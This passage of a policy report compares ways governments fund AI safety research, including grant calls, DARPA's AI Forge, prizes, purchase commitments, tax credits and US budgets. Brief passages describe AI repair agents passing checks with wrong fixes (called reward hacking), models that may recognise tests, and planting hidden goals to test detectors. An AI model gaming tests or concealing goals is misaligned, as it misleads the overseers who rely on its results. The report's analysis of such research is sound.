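At £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later money may have nearly doubled the number. Once an open call has a list of good proposals, a new funder can pay for research straight away, without setting up its own reviews. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly another £18 million, though reviewers may have rejected many of them for good reason.

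Canada paid for its part through CIFAR, a research organisation supported by Canadian governments and private donors. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs $660,000, so the $1 million commitment would cover a second year for only about two of the four unless CIFAR adds more. These grants are much smaller than the overall project's average grant. They brought CIFAR's programme with Canada's AI safety institute to sixteen projects.

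### What the projects study

The grants cover a wide range of fields. LawZero, a charity founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible, because a checker with no aims of its own would have less reason to deceive anyone.

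A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is applying the theory of incentives to AI. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know things that the rule-maker does not. Unlike with people, designers can decide what an AI system remembers, so the team will study whether controlled forgetting could help people shape a system's behaviour.

In Canada, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying language model failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures. Statisticians have methods for estimating such small probabilities, but Jiang argues that people who evaluate language models seldom use them. Competing developers have weak incentives to study rare failures, so this research is a strong candidate for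 public money.

Another project shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capability research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model away from bad solutions. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the grant will have helped to advance capabilities. None of the five criteria deals directly with that risk, though reviewers could have considered it under relevance. A sixth criterion could be the applicants' estimate of how much their work would speed up AI development.

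LawZero's grant also raises a possible conflict of interest, because Bengio has ties to LawZero and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI's rules require it to consider such conflicts from the first stage onwards, and advising a fund is different from choosing its grants. But AISI's announcement mentions Bengio's link to LawZero without discussing the board seat. In a field this small, many of the best advisers will have ties to applicants. If AISI published who stepped aside from which decisions, outsiders could check whether the rules worked.

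### Company money and independence

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. These companies build or sell the systems that the research is about. A fund that depends on them might avoid projects that could embarrass them, or choose topics that help their products. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also linked the new money to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning how far a country depends on foreign technology companies.

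OpenAI responded to the first worry in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, stating that its grant pays for more of the projects that reviewers have already vetted and does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, helps administer the money.

This is a good answer for the first round, because OpenAI joined after AISI had set the questions and received all the applications, so it could hardly have influenced either. The answer is less complete for company funding in general. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and AISI's rules let certain unnamed funders add their own scoring of applications. A company could therefore have had some say over which projects its money supported, although there is no evidence that any company used this to protect itself.

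Funders can also influence research without giving instructions. A researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish a damaging study of a funder's model. AISI relies on companies for early access to their systems, so it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A simple safeguard would be to publish which funder pays for each project and what part that funder played in selecting it. A stronger one would be to reserve taxpayers' money for research that tests the companies' models and claims.

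The companies also have a sensible reason to pay for independent work. OpenAI argues that its own researchers are best placed for projects that need frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that do not fit any company's plans. Those theories will matter most if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems. This matches the calculation about shared assumptions. If OpenAI's own projects all depend on current methods, a theoretical project that is less likely to succeed may still do more to raise the chance that at least one project works.

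Joint funding also weakens the free-rider problem. No developer would gain enough from the programme to pay for all of it, but for each £1 OpenAI contributed, the fund had almost £5 in total. It is unclear how much of the other £4 would have been available without OpenAI, or how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers, since the announcements do not break down the total by funder.

### The missing second round

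When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had replaced the promise with a notice that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gives no reason for the change.

Uncertainty about future funding is the Alignment Project's most serious weakness as a way to build a field. More than 700 teams received no money in the first round, and some may have spent the spring improving their ideas for the second. A mathematician considering a move into alignment needs to know that grants will still be available in three years. One-year projects that began in early 2026 will end before their staff can be sure where to apply next.

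A government could fix the dates of several grant rounds in advance and let the amount in each vary. This would leave it less free to react when the field changes. But it could still revise the priority questions in each round, and researchers would rather compete for an uncertain sum than wait for a call that may never open.

### AI Forge

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA would lead the programme, working with the NSF and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies.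 The programme, AI Forge, launched on 1 June with 15 research challenges, five in each area.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for research teams, justifies public funding on the grounds that private industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. Military users need systems that work in life-or-death situations, operate faster than people can supervise, and connect safely to old equipment. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, adds in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that such research needs both companies' huge models and universities' deeper, slower work, and that neither group can easily combine the two alone.

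The reason is more convincing for some of the challenges than others. Few ordinary customers need to know how a system will behave under attack from a hostile state. But every business that uses AI agents wants to keep them within the limits it has set and find out what went wrong after a failure, so developers may eventually pay for much of that work themselves.

The companies at the workshop knew better than anyone what they were neglecting, but they also had a reason to suggest problems they wanted universities to solve for them. On its programme page, DARPA tells companies that AI Forge lets them draw on the country's best university talent and help shape how the government checks future AI systems. Companies helped set the questions for AI Forge, which probably gives them more influence over the research than a donation would. In the Alignment Project, they supply part of the money after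 the government has set the questions.

A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the programme. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, describes the steps. Riverside posts a call, and universities reply with a summary of up to five pages. A Governing Council picks some to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates the contracts. The winners have 12 months to do the work and must demonstrate the results to the Council.

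AI Forge is therefore less purely directed than DARPA's reputation might suggest. The agencies choose the problems, but the universities propose how to solve them, and a council makes the awards. The one-year limit gives the government most of its control, because it can drop a line of research by not funding it again. But a team working on a hard theoretical problem may find a year too short and be tempted to promise something it can demonstrate in time.

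### Money and restrictions

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its first consultation with universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first call set a limit of $1.5 million, plus computing costs. Six awards at that limit would cost $9 million a year, about a quarter of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. They would also leave at least nine of the original 15 challenges without a project, unless some projects addressed more than one.

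Nearly 130 universities replied to the consultation, which suggests sufficient interest. By late August 2026 the first cycle had closed to applications, and the platform listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. No awards appear to have become public since. More than a year after the AI Action Plan, the programme had produced a research agenda and a large pool of applicants, and it is too early to judge the research.

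Only American universities and military academies may lead projects or join as university partners, and national laboratories cannot take part. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers working in the United States can join in lesser roles with government approval. Many of the strongest machine-learning researchers at American universities come from abroad, so these rules could keep some of the best people from leading projects.

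These limits on foreign researchers do little to keep the benefits of the published research in the United States. The first call was for unclassified fundamental research, and DARPA prefers winners to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would let anyone in the world use a method that few foreigners had been allowed to develop. Security could justify the limits if the research were secret, and they may still protect access to the companies' models or make it easier to move later work into secret projects.

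Each university may also submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. If several arrive, Riverside considers only the first that meets the rules. This keeps the number of applications manageable, but it leaves much of the selection to the universities. A university with ten good teams can still submit only one proposal, and the administrators who choose it may prefer a senior professor to a junior one with a better idea.

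### A list that changes every six months

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. For the second cycle, it replaced the original 15 with nine in four areas, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new area, assurance, concerns how people can justify trusting a system as conditions change. It includes topics from the first list, such as checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. A new challenge is about controlling AI systems that do research and development by themselves.

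Frequent revision suits a field where models change so quickly. AI agents took on a growing share of research during 2026, and a list fixed for five years would soon have missed the dangers this creates. The shorter list may also help a small budget achieve more. But a one-year project will outlast at least one revision, and its topic could disappear from the list before the team has finished. Universities also need time to build expertise, and a professor who hires a student to work on one of today's challenges cannot know whether DARPA will still be interested in it once the student is trained.

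The choice of problems also affects how useful the results would be to other developers. AI Forge defines AI control as techniques that make systems reliably carry out human intent, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. It also includes control work in the more usual sense, such as containing agents that nobody can fully trust. Containment methods are useful to almost any developer. Methods for making a system follow a commander's orders also have wide uses, but they would help a government that wanted to use AI against its own people.

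Some people concerned about alignment still welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that shares Marge's letter to universities, begins with a note from people who consider the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. DARPA openly hopes that secure and reliable systems will support American dominance in AI. But if the results are general and public, a Chinese developer could use them too. Through AI Forge, a government that wants to win the race is therefore paying for research that could reduce the danger whoever wins.

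The NSF had previously tried a more open approach with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme partly funded by Coefficient Giving that took proposals in 2023 and 2024. University teams could ask for up to $800,000 to develop learning systems with demonstrable safety properties. Like the Alignment Project, the programme attracted philanthropic money to a public call and gave researchers only a short period to apply.

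### One manager's plan

Safeguarded AI is a better example of a programme that follows one person's theory. ARIA, which funds it, gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose a goal and pay people to pursue it. The programme has £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

David Dalrymple, the director who designed the programme, wanted AI systems to come with guarantees closer to those that engineers give for a bridge. With help from AI, experts would build a mathematical model of a particular setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes were unacceptable. An AI system would then propose actions, with a proof that, according to the model, the risk of those outcomes was low enough. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before allowing the system to act.

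The original plan divided the work into three parts: mathematical languages and tools, machine learning to produce the models and proofs, and tests on practical problems. Such a programme would be hard to assemble through an open call, because a new mathematical language is of little use here without AI that can write proofs in it, and neither has much value until somebody tries them on a real grid.

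The plan also concentrates the risk. A proof about an electricity grid is only as good as the model of the grid, and nobody knows how to write a complete model of human society or specify everything that could go wrong in it. Großmann's results on the difficulty of verifying neural networks are another reason for doubt, although the gatekeeper only has to check a particular proof, which is much easier than proving a system safe on every possible input. The approach may therefore work well for AI with a narrow job but contribute little to the safety of a general assistant.

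ARIA also helps to fund the Alignment Project. At the project's launch, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the agency, hoped that it and ARIA's directed programme would complement each other in developing mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI. Funders can combine the two approaches, using an open call to look for ideas that a programme manager has missed and a directed programme to build the ones that need several teams.

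The Alignment Project and AI Forge differ on almost every point that matters to an applicant:

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | AISI asks broad questions, and researchers choose the problems and methods | Government agencies list specific challenges after consulting AI companies, and universities propose methods |
| Speed | Almost seven months from launch to the announcement of grants | About ten months from the AI Action Plan to launch, with no active projects listed by late August 2026 |
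| Grant size | £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000 | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, plus computing |
| Length | Usually 6 to 24 months | 12 months |
| Openness | Universities and charities in any country, and some companies | US universities and military academies, with one proposal each per cycle |
| Main weakness | No second round in the year when the government had promised one | Narrow eligibility and challenges that may change before a project ends |

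## Prizes, purchase commitments, tax relief and computing time

With prizes and purchase commitments, the government pays only for results, so it doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but it must define success precisely enough to settle disputes over payment. Tax relief and free computing time are closer to grants, because researchers get them regardless of their results.

| Lever | What the government promises | What triggers payment | Who loses if the research fails |
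|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A fixed sum for the first or best solution | Judges or automatic tests confirm the result | The researchers |
| Purchase commitment | To buy a future product or top up its price | The product meets a specification and customers order it | The company developing it |
| Tax credit | A share of eligible research costs | The company spends the money and files a claim | The company and the government |
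| Computing time | Hours on a public machine, or cloud credits | The funder accepts an application | The government loses the computing and researchers lose their time |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on old ones, in widely used open-source programs. Each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and at least $50,000 of language model credits, then ran its system unaided for about 143 hours.

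A system could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, which it did by submitting an input that crashed the program. A repair earned up to six, because it saves developers more work, and faster answers earned more. The organisers also cut the scores of teams that submitted many wrong answers. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its score. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, led Trail of Bits, a New York company, before this penalty but finished 8.7 points behind it, and so won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

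Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The average cost in the final was about $152 per task. The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

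The improvement between the two rounds doesn't measure the effect of the prize, because language models got better during that year and the organisers changed the rules. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw existed before its repair could count, which penalised teams that were better at repairs. The organisers dropped this requirement for the final.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, conclude that reliability accounted for most of the gap in scores. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Simple existing methods could solve around half of the challenges, and a system that ran them dependably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded careful engineering at least as much as new research, which suits a funder who wants a dependable tool better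 than one who hopes for a scientific breakthrough.

Teams that lose a contest bear their own costs. A team that expects to spend $2 million and has a 10% chance of winning needs a $20 million prize to break even, unless it also values the publicity or the technology. Few university groups can take that risk. DARPA reduced the problem by supplying computing and spreading the money across stages. The three final prizes came to $8.5 million of the $29.5 million that DARPA (2024) planned to award, so most of the money was for earlier stages. In return, finalists had to release their systems as open-source software.

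### Why alignment is harder to score

Finding and repairing software flaws suits a prize because a computer can check most of the answer. The organisers can run an input to see whether it crashes the program. After a repair, they can run the same input again and test whether the program still does its job.

Many bad repairs pass even these checks. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose repair agents for comparison. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended on its own. This is another case of reward hacking, even though the field has unusually clear tests. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but about 16% and 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

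Alignment is hard to verify by testing, because a model that behaves well throughout a test may be aligned or may have learned to recognise tests. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. One alternative in the essay is a grand prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, that pays out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that somebody has solved the problem. The people best qualified to judge would probably include contestants' colleagues and rivals. The prize would also pay nothing for research that cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, though such research could be extremely valuable.

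A government could instead copy the cyber contest by planting the problem itself. It could train some models to pursue a hidden goal, leave others alone, and pay teams that can tell them apart. The organisers would know the right answers. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that a model develops by accident, so teams that can find planted goals might still miss accidental ones.

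*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) recommended that the British government put £50 million into prizes and other pull funding for technology that makes AI safer and more reliable. Its example was a £10 million prize for ways to prove facts about a model without revealing the model itself. An auditor could confirm that a developer had included certain safeguards without seeing its trade secrets. This narrower goal suits a prize better than alignment as a whole, because cryptographers can define what counts as a proof.

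A contest also takes time. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes in various fields and reports that 12 paid out, after a median of three years, while two never did. These are chosen examples, so they don't give a general success rate. Three years is long enough for new models to overtake the work. Zhang and colleagues note that language models became much better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, within months of the final, and that later systems may be able to use simpler designs.

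### The vaccine precedent

A purchase commitment addresses a different fear, that buyers will force down the price once a company has invested in a product. A company that has already built a factory will accept almost any price above its running costs, and a powerful buyer knows this. A company that expects this may never build the factory. An advance market commitment fixes the terms before the company invests, as *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains.

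In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. The donors expected demand of 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year, or 15% of the total, secured 15% of the fund. It would receive this $225 million as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million or so doses, and supply the remaining 236 million at the capped price.

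By 2020, three vaccines had qualified, reaching more than 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is harder to say whether the commitment caused this. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000. The main obstacle was its price, so the commitment did little to speed up research. Pfizer and GSK, the two established manufacturers, received 82% of the money, and shortages still reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014.

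Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. They accept that at least one manufacturer would probably have taken a lower price, but calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if the lower offer carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse.

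A single comparison between two vaccines is modest evidence that the commitment increased supply. The two sides mostly agree about research. Kremer and colleagues describe the vaccine as a technologically close target, since improved versions were already in late trials. The pilot is therefore little evidence that a purchase commitment can bring about a real invention.

This makes it a weak precedent for safety software. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, so there is no factory capacity to pay for, and many of the tools that matter most still need basic research. If the government bought a program and gave it away, the commitment would work much like a prize. It would differ only if payment depended on use, for example £10 million for each frontier developer that ran the tool for a year. The inventor would then have a reason to make something developers were willing to adopt.

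### Commitments to buy AI hardware

Physical equipment is closer to the vaccine case, and Britain has tried a purchase commitment for chips. In November, the UK Government (2025) offered to be the first customer for up to £100 million of high-performance AI chips from British companies. It would pay once the chips reached a performance benchmark, subject to checks on the companies. The science and technology department's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (DSIT, 2026) raised the sum to £150 million for "inference" chips, which run existing models, with the award planned for summer 2026.

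The commitment is meant to build up a British industry and doesn't cover safety tools. But Delaney suggests using the same method for devices that would let a data centre run models but not train new ones. Governments could use such devices to enforce a limit on training, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes. A buyer could specify the devices' price and speed, then hire engineers to try to train a model despite them.

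In the United States, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) likewise recommends purchase commitments only where researchers can define clear milestones, and gives the example of a secure facility for large training runs. For more basic research, it favours fast grants.

Governments can also buy research at an earlier stage. The UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* invited start-ups to work on problems such as hospital waiting lists and cyber security. Wraight (2026) reports in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that the scheme has since grown to £180 million and that its first contracts went to two British companies in December 2026. The companies keep their intellectual property, which may attract good suppliers. For a safety method, however,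 this would be a serious drawback, because the owner could charge other developers to use the method or refuse to let them use it.

### Writing a specification for a safety tool

A government that promises to buy a tool for detecting hidden goals in AI models would have to specify which models the tool must work on, how often it must be right, how much it may cost to run, and who will test it. A first draft of the specification might require the tool to flag at least 90% of models with hidden goals and no more than 5% of models without them.

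A tool that met these numbers could still be nearly useless. If only one model in 1,000 has a hidden goal, testing 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and usually one true alarm. About 98% of the warnings would be wrong, and developers would soon ignore them. A better specification would set the false-alarm rate according to how common hidden goals are, which nobody knows.

Suppliers could also game the test. If the testers always plant hidden goals with the same training method, a tool can learn to spot traces of that method and miss goals that arose in other ways. The government would need secret test models from several independent teams, and new ones for each attempt. It would also have to keep testing after the purchase, since a tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

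Another approach is to specify the outcome but not the method, which leaves inventors free to try anything. *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives the example of a cheap security measure that lowers the risk of someone stealing a model, where independent forecasters judge how much the risk has fallen. But the government would be paying for a change in forecasts, and a persuasive presentation might achieve that for less money than better security would. The proposal is most convincing where an attack team can also test the measure.

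As a further safeguard, the countries receiving doses under the vaccine programme paid part of the price. Kremer and colleagues argue that such payments keep donors from wasting money on products that meet a specification but that nobody wants. A government could similarly ask AI developers to pay a tenth of the price of a safety tool. But developers undervalue protection for outsiders, so they might turn down the tools that most need public money. Their contribution would therefore have to be small, and if they refused to pay, the government should re-examine the tool but not automatically cancel the purchase.

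Companies will lobby over the specification as well. Kremer and colleagues warn that a company with a product close to market has the strongest reason to lobby, and will want rules that fit its own approach and exclude its rivals'. Frontier developers could do the same with safety tools. They know the technology best, so officials would struggle to write a specification without them.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also proposed creating demand through regulation, with a three-year plan to introduce compulsory safety standards for high-risk uses of AI. Developers would then have to buy tools to comply, and the government might not need to buy any. They cite a forecast that the market for such tools will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. If investors believed that forecast, suppliers would have little need for a public guarantee. A guarantee is easier to justify for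 tools against rare catastrophes, because few customers will buy those on their own.

### A higher tax credit for safety research

A tax credit lets a company deduct part of its research spending from its tax bill, and the government does not have to specify a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists tax credits and purchase commitments among the incentives that governments could offer private companies.

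A country that gives a 20% tax credit for all research might raise it to 40% for AI safety. For a developer that spends $50 million a year on safety research, the after-tax cost of each dollar of that research would fall from 80 cents to 60 cents. If the developer then increased its safety budget to $60 million, the government's annual contribution would rise from $10 million to $24 million. The government would be spending an extra $14 million to get $10 million of extra research, which is worse value than a grant.

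The government could apply the higher rate only to spending above the previous year's level. It would then pay $10 million on the original $50 million and only $4 million for the additional $10 million of research. But increasing spending this year would raise next year's threshold, so the company would have less reason to do so.

Relabelling is a bigger problem. If the developer reclassifies $200 million of its ordinary work on training with human feedback as safety research, it gains $40 million in tax relief without doing anything new. Paying only for increases doesn't prevent this, because the relabelled work looks like an increase. Tax inspectors are good at checking whether a company spent the money, but they would also have to judge whether an experiment made a model safer or more capable, which researchers themselves often disagree about.

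A narrow tax credit would be easier to police. It could cover only payments to independent auditors and universities, which can be checked against contracts and invoices, or only work that the company publishes. Each restriction would reduce relabelling but also exclude some good research inside the companies. Even a company that claimed the credit honestly would choose its own research topics. Charities and universities that pay no tax would gain nothing directly, nor would a loss-making start-up unless the government paid the credit in cash.

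### Computing time and access to models

Many academics who want to study AI safety need computing time more than tax relief. A researcher has to run about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. At one cent each, that costs $30,000. If each test is a long task for an AI agent and costs $1, the total is $3 million, more than twice the largest ordinary grant from the Alignment Project.

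The United States offers researchers computing, data and models through the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF has run as a pilot since 2024 with contributions from other agencies and companies. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the NSF launched an operations centre in September 2026 to expand access to these resources.

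Britain's AI Research Resource includes three supercomputers, Isambard-AI, Zenith and DAWN. A new £750 million machine will join them and serve researchers, start-ups and public services, according to the UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a second £750 million investment, in a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Both investments pay for computing in general. Amazon's cloud credits for the Alignment Project are specifically for alignment, but they are worth less than 1% of the cost of either machine.

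General access to computing time may do little for safety, because researchers can use the same chips to make models more capable. A government could reserve a share for safety research. Five per cent of the new £750 million machine would be worth about £37 million, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. DSIT also wants the machine to give new British chips their first real use. This could conflict with supporting safety research, because a safety team that needs to repeat an experiment on a standard model may prefer older chips with well-tested software.

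Researchers need access to models as well as computing. A university can download an open model, change it and examine its internal workings. With a closed model, it can usually only send questions and read the answers, which may be enough to find a failure but not to explain it. Developers have reason to be careful because wider access makes a model easier to steal. They could let approved researchers work on their premises, or they could run experiments for the researchers, though running the experiments would give a company some control over what outsiders learn.

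Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies provide access to models and computing credits. In return, they would get help from government-funded researchers, early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially. This gives companies a good reason to join, but developers outside the consortium might have to wait for a safety method or pay for it. The AI Cyber Challenge was better for the public, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of credits to the finalists and anyone can now use what the teams built.

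## Government AI institutes and the budgets behind them

A government needs staff who understand advanced AI to write a specification for a safety tool or judge which experiments deserve a tax credit. In 2023 Britain set up AISI and the United States set up the centre that is now CAISI to employ such people. Both test advanced models, and AISI also gives grants. Unlike a prize, which needs money only once, an institute needs it every year, and good researchers will leave if they expect the institute to close.

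### An American centre with three names

The American centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre and follow the government's testing guidelines. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name had changed to CAISSI, after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

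According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), NIST wants the centre to lead American testing of commercial AI systems and work with others to secure them, including against cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. The centre would also analyse the most advanced Chinese models and assess how fast AI is progressing. The same plan gives it the commercial aim of speeding up innovation and helping American AI dominate foreign competitors. A tester with that aim has a reason to publicise the faults of a Chinese model and stay quiet about those of an American one. This is a flaw in the centre's design, but it doesn't show that any result was biased.

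The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In early November the centre still had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

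The White House has meanwhile taken a more direct role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials described the new arrangement as informal.

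Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money, and both could happen. The centre stopped publishing after the commerce secretary invited the two White House officials but before the planned move became public, so the timing doesn't show whether the officials were involved.

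### How Congress turns a priority into money

An American agency usually needs two kinds of law. An authorising law creates a body, gives it duties and suggests how much Congress should spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year at a time. CAISI has received appropriations without an authorising law of its own, so the administration can rename or reorganise it without asking Congress.

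A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would change that. The House science committee advanced it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. (The American fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.)

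Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill. A separate draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the centre legal status and also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious. If Congress takes that route, the largely unrelated dispute over state laws may delay the centre's legal status.

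Congress funds the centre through a yearly bill that covers the Commerce and Justice Departments and several science agencies, including NASA and the NSF. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 is worth $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A budget of $10 million is about one dollar in 8,000 of that. Few legislators will fight over so small an amount, but a dispute about the FBI or the census can delay the whole bill, including the centre's money.

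Congress usually sets the budget of such a small office in an explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide their money, rather than in the bill itself. For fiscal 2026, the statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for AI work through the centre. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre $6 million and still followed the instruction.

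Such statements usually lack the full force of law, but agencies tend to follow them because they must ask the same committees for money the next year. Committees also use them to monitor agencies' spending. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says agencies must report any programme that runs more than 10% over its expected cost.

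Even after Congress approves money, an agency can't spend it until the executive branch has reviewed its spending plan. In June 2026, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for the fiscal year that ended in September. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that legislators at a July hearing asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Kratsios said he didn't know the details, and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

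The budget process is slow compared with AI development. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. An official who noticed a new danger that month could ask for money to study it but would wait at least 16 months for a normal appropriation. In that time, DARPA could revise AI Forge's list of research challenges twice.

### The fight over the 2027 budget

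Gates and Szakal put the centre's current funding at $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million in the congressional statement, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. The request exceeds what Obernolte's bill would authorise. Congress can appropriate more than the authorised amount, but a low figure in the law gives opponents of an increase an easy argument.

The centre would get the extra $17 million while the rest of NIST shrank. The administration wants to cut the agency's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the laboratories outside the centre would lose about 16%. The House's version gives the laboratory programmes $725.4 million. AI testing requires some of the same skills as NIST's measurement and cybersecurity work. If the centre has to borrow experts from laboratories that are losing staff, it will benefit less from the extra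 money.

The Senate's version would give NIST about $1.1 billion in total, and the House's would give it $1.3 billion. The House figure includes $275 million for projects that members chose for their own districts, such as equipment for a local university. Without those projects, the House total is about $1.03 billion. Neither total determines the centre's share.

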